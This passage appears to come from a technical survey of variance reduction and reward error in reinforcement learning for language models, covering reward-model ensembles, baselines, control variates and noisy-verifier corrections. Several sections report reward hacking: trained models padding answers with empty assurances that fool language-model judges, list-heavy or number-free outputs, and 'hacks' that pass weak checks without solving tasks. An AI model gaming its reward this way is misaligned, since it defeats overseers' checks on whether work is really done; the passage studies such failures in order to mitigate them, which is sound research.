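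A rise in disagreement between reward models over the whole run is more informative. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked the same summaries during reinforcement learning. The rankings grew less alike as training went on, and diverged most when the penalty for drifting from the starting model was weak. Growing disagreement can therefore show that the language model now writes responses unlike those the reward models were trained on, but steady agreement doesn't show that the rewards are still accurate.

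Selecting training prompts by disagreement has not yet shown a clear benefit. In a pilot by Afrin and Shihab using direct preference optimisation, training on prompts with high disagreement gave a held-out score 0.023 higher than training on random prompts, but the 95% interval over three training seeds ran from −0.023 to 0.069.

### What selection does to the remaining error

Even a small shared error matters if training seeks out the responses where it is largest. The simplest case is best-of-$K$ selection, in which a model writes $K$ responses and the program keeps the one with the highest average score. If the average error has variance $v$ and tails no heavier than those of a bell curve, Afrin and Shihab prove that the selected response's score exceeds its quality on average by at most

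$$\sqrt{2v\log K}$$

apart from the prompt-level offset. The loss in quality, compared with the best of the $K$ responses, is on average at most twice this amount. The proof bounds the largest of $K$ errors, since the selected response can't have a larger error than that.

In the running example without scoring noise, the bound on overstatement for one judge is 0.68 points with eight responses and 0.87 with 32. For five judges, it is 0.52 with eight responses and 0.68 with 32, so five judges with 32 responses have the same bound as one judge with eight. The bound keeps growing as responses are added, but slowly, because it scales with the square root of the logarithm of their number.

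Reinforcement learning is a harder case. Each update changes which responses the model writes, and the bound holds for such an adaptive search only if the errors stay within the same limits given everything that came before. That condition fails if the model learns a new way to get high scores from the judges. Afrin and Shihab state that their guarantee does not cover training in which the model keeps changing in this way.

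They also measured selection with real reward models. Four models from three families had an effective number of about 1.5, measured against a held-out reward model. With 32 responses per prompt from a small generator, the overstatement fell from 1.19 with one reward model to 0.80 with four, in units of the calibrated scores. For another generator, it fell from 1.27 to 0.69. The loss in quality fell less, from 1.80 to 1.62 for the first generator and from 1.72 to 1.45 for the second. Noise in the held-out model may have made the effective number look too low.

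A further audit replaced the learned standard with exact answers to school mathematics problems. It tested every combination of five reward models and six rules for combining them. Averaged over the possible panels, using all five models raised the share of correct selected answers by 2.8 percentage points over a single model, with an interval from 0.3 to 5.8. The plain mean selected a correct answer on 10.0% of the prompts. The other five rules did so on 7.5% to 10.8%, and none differed reliably from the mean. Only 3% of the generator's attempts were correct and the test had 120 prompts, so the audit could have missed a moderate advantage for one of the rules.

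### Training against an ensemble

The idea of protecting a training run with several reward models became popular in 2023. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human raters. It labelled pairs of responses, and the researchers reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among people. They then trained five much smaller reward models on the same labels, with only the random seed differing, and combined their scores in three ways:

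$$R_{\text{mean}}=\frac1J\sum_j r_j,\qquad R_{\text{min}}=\min_j r_j,\qquad R_{\text{unc}}=R_{\text{mean}}-\lambda D$$

Worst-case optimisation uses the lowest reward that any ensemble member gives, and uncertainty-weighted optimisation penalises disagreement among the members. A response gets a high reward under either rule only if no member rates it much lower than the others do.

With the reversed labels and up to 12,500 responses per prompt, best-of-$n$ selection with an ensemble gave a final score up to about 75% higher, as measured by the large reward model, than selection with a single small reward model. Without reversed labels, the improvement was about 30%. Selection using the minimum or the uncertainty penalty showed no over-optimisation, but selection using the mean did when the labels were noisy. In PPO training, the minimum and the uncertainty penalty reduced over-optimisation,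 and adding a small drift penalty of 0.01 prevented it. A single reward model needed a drift penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final score.

Coste and colleagues concluded that conservative rules practically eliminate over-optimisation in best-of-$n$ selection. Their setup favoured that result because the large reward model defined true quality, so any tendency it had to score long answers higher counted as quality. In practice, a reward model trained on human choices learns such tendencies as errors, and so do all the other models in the ensemble.

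Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data and got a less favourable result in the same year. They pretrained five copies of the T5 language model from scratch at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. This let them compare ensembles whose members differed from pretraining onwards with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. On a summarisation task, they used the largest reward models to select the best of several summaries. The selected summaries beat the starting model's 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with five fine-tuning seeds and 90% with five pretraining seeds. Taking the plain mean of the ensemble's scores was usually the best or nearly the best way to combine them, and taking the minimum was generally worse than the alternatives.

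In many reinforcement learning runs, quality fell while the reward rose. This happened most often with a single reward model and least often with ensembles whose members were pretrained differently. An evaluator trained on the same preference data as the reward models detected less of this decline than a separate language model did, so checking whether an ensemble is working requires an evaluator that was not trained on that data.

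Some errors persisted in every ensemble. Assistants trained for helpfulness wrote about half of their answers as lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source. Models trained to summarise accurately instead wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, since a summary that claims less is harder to contradict. Every member of the ensemble rewarded the same habit, so even the lowest score among them would have risen. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models agree too much on text far from their training data because they all extend the same patterns.

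Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that averaging $n$ reward models brings the trained model's reward towards the ideal at a rate of $n^{-1/2}$, under assumptions they call mild. The reward converges to the ideal only if the reward models' errors average out. If those errors have a correlation of 0.5, the typical error of the average levels off at 71% of a single model's. They also find that reward errors do more damage as the drift penalty gets weaker, which fits Coste and colleagues' finding that ensembles and a small penalty work well together.

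An experiment with language-model judges showed how a shared error can ruin a training run. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K without using the correct answers. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that an evaluator would answer "Yes" when asked whether the solution was correct. With the model as its own evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, close to the result of training with rewards based on the correct answers. In a much longer run, the reward kept rising while accuracy collapsed, because the model had learned to fill its solutions with empty assurances and repetitions of the final answer.

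They then averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the model itself and fixed models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward curve became smoother, as the variance formula predicts, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. The model had found stock phrases that most of the evaluators accepted.

This result is stronger evidence against relying on a panel than it would be with an ordinary average, because averaging logarithms lets one firm objection lower the reward more. If three evaluators give a solution a 90% chance of being correct and the fourth gives it 1%, the reward is the same as if all four had said 29%, while an ordinary average would be 68%. Training still found solutions to which few evaluators objected. However, one of the four evaluators was the model in training, so its standards could shift along with its answers. Telling the evaluators the correct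 answer on 1% of the prompts largely prevented the collapse, whereas adding another evaluator had not.

### Mean, minimum or merged weights

The choice of rule depends on which errors the members don't share. Suppose five judges would give a response the same score, but one or all of them make an error of two points. The table shows how much this changes the combined score, with $\lambda=0.5$ for the uncertainty penalty. The last columns give the total variance within a prompt for the running example, where one call to one judge has a variance of 1.00, and the number of models run for each response.

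| Rule | One of five scores 2 too high | One of five scores 2 too low | All five score 2 too high | Variance, noisy judges | Models run per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | +0.4 | −0.4 | +2 | 0.44 | 5 |
| Minimum | 0 | −2 | +2 | 0.62 | 5 |
| Mean minus 0.5 × variance | +0.08 | −0.72 | +2 | 0.48 | 5 |
| Merged weights (reward models only) | About +0.4 | About −0.4 | +2 | – | 1 |

The minimum prevents one judge's mistakenly high score from raising the reward, but it also lets one mistakenly low score reduce the reward for a good response. It is noisier than the mean because it uses only the lowest score. The conservative rules therefore suit reward models that always give the same response the same score. With noisy judges, it makes sense to average several scores from each judge before taking the minimum, though this multiplies the number of calls. No rule in the table reduces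 an error that all five judges share.

Conservative rules also need scores that are comparable across models. A reward model trained on preferences learns only the differences between responses to the same prompt, so all its scores for that prompt may include an arbitrary constant. Subtracting the baseline removes these constants from a mean of the models' scores, but they can change which model gives the minimum. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this by adding a term to the training loss that keeps the sum of each pair's scores close to zero. The uncertainty penalty also depends on scale. Doubling all scores doubles the mean but quadruples the variance, so $\lambda$ must be retuned whenever the scoring scale changes.

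Even the mean depends on each judge's scale, because a judge that spreads its scores widely influences the mean more than one that uses only 6 and 7. Afrin and Shihab standardise each judge's scores using a separate set of responses. Fixing this conversion before training avoids the problems of dividing by each group's standard deviation.

Merging the reward models' weights avoids most of the compute needed to run an ensemble, because only one model has to run. WARM, which Ramé and colleagues proposed in 2024, averages the parameters of several fine-tuned reward models into a single network. If the models' parameters are close together, the merged network's score is approximately the mean of their scores, because a function is nearly linear over a short distance. Merging should then reduce unshared errors about as much as averaging the scores does. However, parameters are usually close enough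 only when the models were fine-tuned from the same pretrained network. WARM therefore lacks the pretraining diversity that helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, and, like averaging scores, it doesn't remove errors that every model shares.

In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) tested all these rules as baselines for their own method, which trains several expert blocks inside one reward model and then merges them. In PPO training with a 1.1-billion-parameter model, their merged model generally reached higher quality scores than WARM and the three output-based ensembles when training activated four or six experts at a time. This is weak evidence that merging can replace running an ensemble while using less compute. The evaluator was trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so any error they all learned from that data counted as quality. The reward models were also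 poor; the ensemble mean chose the preferred answer only 55.0% of the time on a helpfulness test. The comparison between WARM and the mean is also confounded, because WARM merged three models trained with different learning rates, while the mean used four with different seeds.

Language-model judges can't usually be merged, but a small panel of them gives most of the available benefit. At a correlation of 0.4, two equally good judges are worth 1.43 independent ones, three are worth 1.67 and five are worth 1.92, with a ceiling of 2.5. A third judge costs as much as the second but adds about half as much. If scoring noise is the main problem, spending the money on extra calls to the best judge is usually better than adding judges.

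## Control variates that go beyond a baseline

A control variate is a quantity with a known mean that the program subtracts to reduce variance. A baseline is the simplest example. A cheap judge's scores can also enter the update as a control variate, which reduces the noise in an expensive judge's scores without adding the cheap judge's own errors. Averaging the scores of a panel, by contrast, puts every judge's errors into the reward.

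### The general formula

Let $X$ be the estimate and $Z$ a correlated quantity whose mean is known. The corrected estimate is $X-\beta(Z-\mathbb{E}[Z])$. The part in brackets averages zero, so the expected value stays the same for any fixed $\beta$, while the variance becomes

$$\mathrm{Var}(X)-2\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(X,Z)+\beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(Z)$$

The variance of $X-\beta(Z-\mathbb{E}[Z])$ is smallest at $\beta^*=\mathrm{Cov}(X,Z)/\mathrm{Var}(Z)$, where it equals $(1-\rho^2)\,\mathrm{Var}(X)$, with $\rho$ the correlation between $X$ and $Z$. A correlation of 0.5 removes only 25% of the variance, 0.8 removes 64% and 0.95 removes 90%. The coefficient needn't be exact. Setting it 20% too high or too low loses 4% of the reduction, but setting it to twice the best value loses all of it.

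A baseline is the case where $X=r\,s$, the reward times the score vector, and $Z=s$. Subtracting $b\,s$ gives $(r-b)\,s$, which has the same mean as $X$ because the score vector averages zero, as shown in the first section.

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this form where the usual argument for baselines fails. Its method averages the score vectors of only the correct responses, so the divisor depends on the whole group. It then subtracts the average score vector of all the responses, which still has mean zero. In the paper's tests, this generally lowered gradient variance, mostly when there were few responses per prompt, but no theorem guarantees it.

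### The variance-minimising baseline

A baseline is one number shared by billions of gradient components, so the best baseline minimises their total variance. Setting the derivative of $\mathbb{E}[\|s\|^2(r-b)^2]$ with respect to $b$ to zero gives the length-weighted mean reward from the first section, $b^*=\mathbb{E}[\|s\|^2r]/\mathbb{E}[\|s\|^2]$. This equals the covariance of $rs$ and $s$ divided by the variance of $s$, each summed over the parameters. Weaver and Tao derived it in 2001.

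How much the best baseline improves on the mean reward depends on how closely length and reward are related. Suppose a model solves a problem half the time and its wrong answers have three times the squared length of its right ones. The best baseline is then 0.25, compared with a mean reward of 0.5, and using it lowers the length-weighted squared advantage by 25%. If wrong answers have only 1.5 times the squared length, the reduction is 4%.

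Training programs rarely compute this baseline because they never see the individual lengths. They run one backward pass for the summed gradient of many responses, and separate lengths would require a separate pass for each. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimal Token Baseline*, estimate the lengths from probabilities that the model has already computed. If $\pi(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at some position and the model picked token $y_t$, their estimate of the squared length for that token is

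$$\hat w_t=1-2\pi(y_t)+\sum_v\pi(v)^2$$

Each token's weight is the squared length of the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the logits. If one token has a probability of 90% and another has 10%, the likely token gets a weight of 0.02 and the unlikely one gets 1.62, so unlikely tokens count for much more when sampled.

The method then gives each token position its own baseline, which is the average of the responses' rewards weighted by $\hat W_t$, the sum of each response's estimates up to that position. Suppose three responses score 5, 6 and 8. If their sums at some position are 10, 10 and 20, the baseline there is 6.75. If the sums at a later position are 40, 30 and 30, the baseline falls to 6.2.

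The exact optimal baseline for a token depends on the inner products between the score vectors of different tokens. Computing these would take far too much memory, so Li, Xu and colleagues assume in their derivation that the vectors point in similar directions. That can't be true on average, because the inner product of the score vectors of two different tokens has mean zero when the model samples its own text. Their analysis also implies that the baseline should stay close to the plain mean early in a response, but the method uses the weighted mean throughout.

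The practical version also includes the response's own reward in its baseline. With the plain group mean, this shrinks every advantage by the same factor, but here the factor is one minus the response's share of the weights. In a group of four, a response with half the total weight has its advantage halved, while one with a sixth of the weight keeps 83% of its advantage. Responses with many surprising tokens get more weight, so the method shrinks their updates more. This is a bias, but it may partly explain why training was steadier.

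### Results for the token baseline

Li, Xu and colleagues trained two Qwen models on mathematics. The 8-billion-parameter model had no tools, while the 7-billion-parameter model could run Python code for up to five turns. Each prompt had 16 responses, and the rewards were exact marks. The table gives the average percentage accuracy over 32 attempts per question.

| Baseline or method | AIME 2024, no tools | AIME 2025, no tools | AIME 2024, tools | AIME 2025, tools |
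|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group mean (GRPO) | 31.35 | 25.31 | 27.60 | 18.54 |
| Leave-one-out mean (RLOO) | 28.96 | 24.38 | 25.00 | 20.10 |
| Weighted by response length | 35.31 | 27.29 | 29.90 | 20.83 |
| Weighted by estimated squared length, whole response | 33.13 | 30.10 | 30.63 | 21.15 |
| Filtering of invalid attempts (SimpleTIR) | – | – | 37.91 | 26.67 |
| Weighted by estimated squared length, per token | 37.29 | 30.31 | 41.46 | 28.13 |

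Each figure is the highest score the run reached. All the competing runs collapsed, and most of the tool-using ones did so within about 100 steps, so the scores largely reflect how long each method stayed stable. The paper doesn't report variation between runs.

The token baseline performed about as well with four responses per prompt as with 32, while using 66% fewer tokens without tools and 68% fewer with tools. Replacing the estimated squared lengths with response length made training collapse early. Response length is a poor substitute because longer responses within a group could have smaller estimated squared lengths.

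None of these runs used a noisy judge, and better weighting, like any other choice of baseline, would leave the scoring noise in place.

### Control variates that depend on the response

A baseline may not depend on the token that it helps to reward. A control variate can, if the program adds back its average. Let $\hat Q(v)$ be a critic's prediction of the final score if the next token is $v$. The contribution of position $t$ becomes

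$$\left(r-\hat Q(y_t)\right)s_t+\sum_v\pi(v)\,\hat Q(v)\,s_t(v)$$

where $s_t(v)$ is the score vector for token $v$ at that position. The program knows the probability of every token, so it can compute the sum exactly, and the expected gradient is correct however poor the predictions are. Q-Prop, which Gu, Lillicrap and colleagues published in 2017, applied this idea to simulated control tasks with a learned critic.

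In *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Tucker and colleagues found that action-dependent baselines did not reduce variance more than an ordinary learned baseline did on the usual benchmarks. They checked the published code and traced most of the reported gains to implementation choices that differed from the methods described in the papers.

The gain would be small for text because even a perfect $\hat Q$ removes only the variance that comes from the choice of the next token. In a rough calculation where a response has 300 tokens that contribute equally to the stable spread of 0.36, each token accounts for 0.0012 of a total variance of 1.0. The rest comes from later tokens and scoring noise.

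The gain can be much larger when a response consists of only a few decisions. Zhao, Zhang and Wang (2026) also show in *Variance-Optimal Control Variates for Learning with Black-Box Feedback* that exact predictions may not give the lowest variance. In their smallest example, a model with one parameter makes two choices, each equally likely to be yes or no, and gets a reward of 1 if both are yes. The plain gradient has a variance of 3/16. Exact predictions reduce it to 3/64, and a further correction reduces it to zero.

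Exact predictions minimise the variance of each decision's term separately. When two decisions share parameters, their terms also vary together, and the correction uses this to cancel more noise. In a family of two-decision examples, it removes a fraction of the remaining variance equal to the squared cosine between the decisions' input directions in the network, so it removes nothing when those directions are perpendicular.

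Zhao and colleagues tested this on portfolio choice, choosing tools for an agent, and job scheduling. Response-dependent predictions sped up learning on all three tasks, and the correction sped it up further, though only slightly on scheduling. The predictions came from a model of the reward fitted to past outcomes, which became useful once the data contained about one expected success per task.

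The two discrete tasks had only four decisions each and at most 625 possible outputs, so the program could enumerate every continuation, which is impossible for ordinary text. The theory also assumes that the same output always gets the same reward. Independent scoring noise would add variance that the correction can't remove.

### Combining a cheap judge and an expensive one

For long text, predicting the score of the finished response makes more sense. A judge that uses little compute can supply that prediction. The program can't sum over every possible response, but it can estimate this judge's average score by giving it more responses than the judge that uses more compute.

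Suppose the cheap judge scores all $N$ responses in a batch and the expensive judge scores a random $n$ of them. Write $\hat g_E$ for the gradient from the $n$ expensive scores, $\hat g_C$ for the gradient from the cheap scores of the same responses, and $\hat g_{C,\text{all}}$ for the gradient from all the cheap scores. The combined estimate is

$$\hat g=\hat g_E+\beta\left(\hat g_{C,\text{all}}-\hat g_C\right)$$

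Both cheap gradients have the same expected value, so their difference averages zero and the expected update is that of the expensive judge. With the best $\beta$, the variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat g)=\left[1-\left(1-\frac nN\right)\rho^2\right]\mathrm{Var}(\hat g_E)$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two judges' contributions to the gradient. If the expensive judge scores a quarter of the responses and the correlation is 0.8, the factor is 1 − 0.75 × 0.64 = 0.52. Without the cheap judge, the expensive one would have to score 48% of the responses to match this.

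In code, the method replaces each response's reward. With $r_C$ and $r_E$ for the cheap and expensive scores and $f=n/N$, an unselected response gets $\beta r_C$ and a selected one gets

$$\beta r_C+\frac{r_E-\beta r_C}{f}$$

For example, with $\beta=1$, a cheap score of 7 and an expensive score of 5, the reward is 7 if the response isn't selected and 7 + 4 × (5 − 7) = −1 if it is. The average over the random selection is 0.75 × 7 + 0.25 × (−1) = 5, which equals the expensive score.

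The benefit depends on how well the two judges' scores correlate within prompts, after subtracting a good baseline from each judge's scores. Suppose the expensive judge measures quality exactly, and the cheap judge is the one in the running example, whose single scores correlate with quality at only 0.5 within a prompt. The variance factor is then 0.81. If both judges agreed on each prompt's average, the correlation across all prompts would be about 0.92, and using it to calculate the benefit would greatly overstate it.

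Averaging four calls to the cheap judge per response raises the within-prompt correlation to 0.69 and lowers the factor to 0.64. With unlimited calls, the factor would be 0.48. Noise in the expensive judge also lowers the correlation, and calls to the cheap judge can't reduce that noise.

The best share of responses to score expensively depends on cost. Let $c_0$ be the cost of generating a response, training on it and scoring it cheaply, and $c_1$ the cost of an expensive score. Minimising the variance for a fixed budget gives

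$$f^*=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho^2}{\rho^2}\times\frac{c_0}{c_1}}$$

with a maximum of 1. At a correlation of 0.8, a quarter is the best share if the expensive score costs nine times $c_0$. The variance is then 32% lower than if the same budget paid for expensive scores on every response. At a correlation of 0.5, the best share rises to 58% and the saving shrinks to 4%. If the expensive score costs no more than $c_0$, the saving is only 2% even at 0.8. (The formula treats responses as independent, so it ignores the effects of grouping them by prompt.)

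### Why mixing the scores is different

A simpler method uses the expensive score where there is one and the cheap score everywhere else. It has less variance than the control variate, but it changes the expected reward. The table assumes that the two judges' scores have a correlation of 0.8 and equal spread, and that the baselines are good. Variance is measured relative to using only the expensive scores, which cover a quarter of the responses.

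| Method | Expensive calls, share of responses | Relative variance | Cheap judge's systematic error that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive scores alone | 25% | 1.00 | 0% |
| Control variate, best β (0.8) | 25% | 0.52 | 0% |
| Control variate, β = 1 | 25% | 0.55 | 0% |
| Mix: expensive where available, otherwise cheap | 25% | 0.25 | 75% |
| Cheap scores alone | 0% | 0.25 | 100% |
| Expensive scores for every response | 100% | 0.25 | 0% |

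If the cheap judge overscores confident answers by 0.6 points, the mix still overscores them by 0.45 points. The control variate removes the cheap judge's bias on average but leaves the expensive judge's systematic error in full. The mix has lower gradient variance, so someone who compared only variances would choose it.

When the reward and the control variate have equal variance, using a coefficient of $\beta=1$ reduces variance only if their correlation is above 0.5. At a correlation of 0.3, it raises the variance by 40%. Estimating $\beta$ from earlier batches avoids this and keeps the update unbiased.

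The program must choose at random which responses to send to the expensive judge. If it sends only uncertain cases, like the method mentioned in the first section, it won't correct the cheap scorer's confident mistakes. Some responses can be more likely to be chosen than others, as long as every response has a nonzero probability and the program divides each correction by the probability of choosing that response.

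*KL for a KL* (Oh, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar contrast when training one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. It approximates the difference between the two models' next-token probabilities using only the student's most likely tokens. Using this approximation as the training loss changed the objective and brought little improvement, while using it as a baseline left the expected gradient unchanged and gave substantial gains. The baseline version matched an exact calculation over the full vocabulary and took up to 57.7% less time.

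### Evidence from language-model training

The method for two judges has precedents outside language models. *Multifidelity Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (2022) combines a low-compute simulation with an accurate one to estimate the value of actions, and *A Multi-Fidelity Control Variate Approach for Policy Gradient Estimation* (2025) does the same for policy gradients. Statisticians call the approach prediction-powered inference, in which many machine predictions supplement a few trusted labels.

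There is little evidence from language models. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe *ABC-Align* as the first work to scale up a prediction-powered method for this kind of training. Their largest experiments used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, trained with GRPO on school mathematics and with direct preference optimisation on chat data. They report better results than earlier methods for combining human and machine labels, but their method is deliberately biased.

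The reason for the bias is that extra cheap labels can't remove all the variance. With $n$ trusted labels, an unbiased estimate keeps at least $1-\rho^2$ of the variance of those labels alone, or 36% at a correlation of 0.8. Frankel and colleagues therefore give the trusted labels' correction a weight

$$a=\frac{B^2}{B^2+S/n}$$

where $B$ is the length of the bias in the cheap gradient and $S/n$ the smallest variance that an unbiased estimate can reach. If $B^2$ equals $S/n$, the weight is one half. The expected squared error is then half that of the best unbiased estimate, but half the bias remains in every update.

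This rule minimises the error of a single step. Over many steps, independent noise partly cancels while a consistent bias accumulates, so the rule may leave too much bias when the model can learn to exploit the cheap judge.

*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the case of two judges. A weak check scored every response, and a strong check examined some of the passing ones for "hacks", responses that passed without solving the task. In one method, the strong check was applied to a random 28% of the passing responses, and the corrected reward above was used with $\beta=1$. In arithmetic puzzles, a passing response got 1.2 and the intended reward for a hack was −0.8, so a hack caught by the strong check got 1.2 − 2.0/0.28 = −5.94.

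This method reduced hacking on the puzzles, but in three seeds its final accuracy on new problems was 6.1 to 11.8 points below that of a biased method with the same budget. The biased method checked whole groups, starting with those that had the fewest passing responses. Checking every passing response gave accuracy within about two points of the biased method, so the strong check itself did not cause the lower accuracy.

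Dividing by the group's standard deviation may explain part of the loss, because it biases the corrected reward. A caught hack in a group of eight can't have an advantage below −2.47, however extreme its reward, and every other response in the group then gets an advantage of about 0.35, including any unchecked hacks. For a group of four hacks and four failures, Li, Wang and colleagues calculated the expected total advantage of the hacks, divided by the group size. It was 0.468 without checks, −0.468 with every hack checked and 0.016 with the random correction, so the random correction hardly discouraged hacking in such a group.

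Li, Wang and colleagues also tested a correction that remains unbiased after division because it applies the extra weight to the advantages instead of the rewards. It finished 8.0 to 11.5 points below the biased method on the puzzles but came close to it on programming problems. They attribute the loss on the puzzles to the randomness of the correction and the choice of groups to check.

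## Systematic reward errors and their correction

Correcting a cheap judge with an expensive one leaves the expensive judge's errors in the reward, and using a panel of judges leaves in the errors its members share. Every run therefore trains partly on systematic error, and reducing variance doesn't change the size of that error, but it can change how quickly the model learns it.

### A cleaner gradient of the wrong reward

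Let $Q$ be the model's average true quality and $E$ its average systematic reward error. With an unbiased baseline the expected update is $\nabla Q+\nabla E$, so a small step of size $\eta$ changes quality on average by about

$$\eta\left(\|\nabla Q\|^2+\nabla Q\cdot\nabla E\right)$$

Neither term depends on the variance of the gradient, so a better baseline neither causes nor prevents a fall in quality at any given point in training. Quality falls when the second term is negative and larger in magnitude than the first. This becomes more likely as the model runs out of real improvements, because the first term shrinks with the square of $\nabla Q$ and the second only in proportion to it.

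Lower variance can reduce the number of steps a run takes to reach its peak quality. It permits a higher learning rate, and an optimiser such as Adam lengthens its steps automatically because it divides by the recent size of the gradient, which is mostly noise. In the running example with eight responses, scoring each response four times lowers the average squared advantage from 1.14 to 0.59. If noise dominates the gradient, Adam's average step along the signal becomes $\sqrt{1.14/0.59}=1.39$ times as long. A run whose quality would have peaked at step 1,000 would then peak at about step 720.

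This is a deduction that the baseline studies described earlier did not test. A direct test would compare training runs that use different baselines but the same flawed reward, tracking an independent measure of quality throughout.

The best-known measurements of over-optimisation suggest that the peak depends on how far the model has moved. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, had a large reward model stand in for human judgement. It labelled the data for smaller reward models and then graded the language models trained against them. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, a standard measure of how much a model's output probabilities have changed. In reinforcement learning, the gain in quality followed

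$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

with $a$ and $b$ depending on the reward model. This curve peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$. With $a=1$ and $b=0.4$, for example, quality is highest at a distance of 4.5 and is back at its starting level at 12.2. A penalty for drifting did not raise the quality reached at a given distance, so it worked much like stopping early.

If a cleaner gradient moves the model along the same curve, the model reaches the peak sooner and the peak is no lower. The peak may be slightly higher, because noise moves the model at random, which adds distance without adding reward. Lower variance is therefore harmless if training stops at the peak, but it hurts when the number of steps is fixed, because the model goes further past the peak.

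Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training is slow if the reward model gives a prompt's likely responses nearly equal scores, even if it ranks every pair of responses correctly. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the reward variance to the power −1/3, so dividing the variance by eight doubles this lower bound. A less accurate reward model whose scores are more spread out can therefore produce a better language model in the same time.

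The variance in this theorem is the stable spread, which is 0.36 in the running example. It excludes scoring noise, so the theorem doesn't support using noisy judges. It includes systematic reward error, which can widen the spread, so the measured reward may rise faster without any improvement in the answers.

### Undoing a verifier's wrong marks

A verifier's errors are easier to treat because two rates can describe them: $\rho^+$ for false acceptances and $\rho^-$ for false rejections. As the first section showed, if the chance of an error depends only on whether the response is correct, the errors only shorten the expected gradient, multiplying it by $J=1-\rho^+-\rho^-$ (Youden's index). Both rates depend on what counts as correct. Gupta and Joshi note that accepting a correct answer reached through flawed steps is a false acceptance if the reward is meant to reflect valid reasoning.

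El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, undo the shrinkage with a method from supervised learning with noisy labels. They replace each observed mark $\tilde r$ by

$$\hat r=\frac{\tilde r-\rho^+}{1-\rho^+-\rho^-}$$

With 20% false acceptances and 10% false rejections, $J$ is 0.7. An accepted answer gets a corrected reward of 0.8/0.7 = 1.14, and a rejected one gets −0.2/0.7 = −0.29. The average is then 0.9 × 1.14 − 0.1 × 0.29 = 1 for a right answer and 0.2 × 1.14 − 0.8 × 0.29 = 0 for a wrong one, which match the true rewards.

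Dividing by 0.7 also multiplies the variance of the rewards by 1/0.49 = 2.04. Signal and noise grow together, so the corrected rewards carry no more information than the uncorrected ones. The last column of the table gives the number of responses either version needs to match the signal-to-noise ratio of exact marks.

| Chance of a right answer | Variance, exact marks | Variance, noisy marks | Variance, corrected marks | Responses needed, relative to exact marks |
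|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.090 | 0.197 | 0.402 | 4.5 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.248 | 0.505 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 0.090 | 0.141 | 0.288 | 3.2 |

Most training programs subtract the group mean, and then even less of the correction survives. The term $\rho^+$ is the same for every response and drops out, which leaves

$$\hat r_i-\bar{\hat r}=\frac{\tilde r_i-\bar{\tilde r}}{J}$$

If the rates are the same for all prompts, the correction multiplies every advantage in the run by the same constant. Dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels this constant, as El Mansouri and colleagues themselves point out.

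Cai and colleagues use the same correction and a second one that requires only the rate of false rejections, $\rho^-$. The second reweights the score vectors so that the expected update points in the right direction. It gives accepted answers a weight of $\rho^-$ and rejected answers a weight of $-(1-\rho^-)$, which average zero over right answers and $-J$ over wrong ones. These weights equal the uncorrected reward minus the constant baseline $1-\rho^-$. Subtracting a constant baseline doesn't change the expected update, so the uncorrected reward already had the right expected direction. Cai and colleagues found the second correction more stable under heavy noise, which makes sense because it never divides by $J$. At error rates of 40% and 50%, dividing by $J$ would multiply every reward by ten.

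### Where the gains from correction come from

El Mansouri and colleagues nevertheless report large gains. They trained two small models on GSM8K, the school mathematics problems used earlier, with five responses per prompt. The main runs subtracted the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation. In one experiment they flipped exact marks at random, with known rates:

| False acceptances, false rejections | $J$ | Qwen3-0.6B, uncorrected | Corrected | Llama-3.2-1B, uncorrected | Corrected |
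|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 74.33% | – | 65.69% | – |
| 5%, 15% | 0.8 | 71.11% | 71.78% | 60.11% | 70.55% |
| 10%, 20% | 0.7 | 69.40% | 71.17% | 59.84% | 71.04% |
| 20%, 30% | 0.5 | 65.92% | 70.58% | 52.99% | 68.51% |
| 30%, 40% | 0.3 | 62.21% | 68.31% | 50.18% | 54.66% |
| 40%, 50% | 0.1 | 48.38% | 56.34% | 34.98% | 38.53% |

Another experiment used real reward models, counting positive scores as 1 and negative scores as 0, with the error rates estimated beforehand. The correction raised Qwen's accuracy by 2.3 points with each of two reward models, and Llama's by 4.5 and 6.7 points. On programming problems, it raised accuracy from 9.01% to 10.50% for Qwen and from 8.55% to 8.68% for Llama.

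Multiplying the advantages by a constant can produce gains only through parts of the training setup that don't scale with the reward. The runs used a drift penalty of 0.01, and multiplying the advantages by $1/J$ has the same effect as lowering that penalty to $0.01J$. The runs also clipped the gradient norm at 1.0, and larger advantages make gradients reach that limit more often. The AdamW optimiser cancels nearly all of the remaining change in gradient scale. An uncorrected run with a penalty of $0.01J$ and a clipping threshold of $J$ should therefore match the corrected run almost exactly, but El Mansouri and colleagues do not report such a control.

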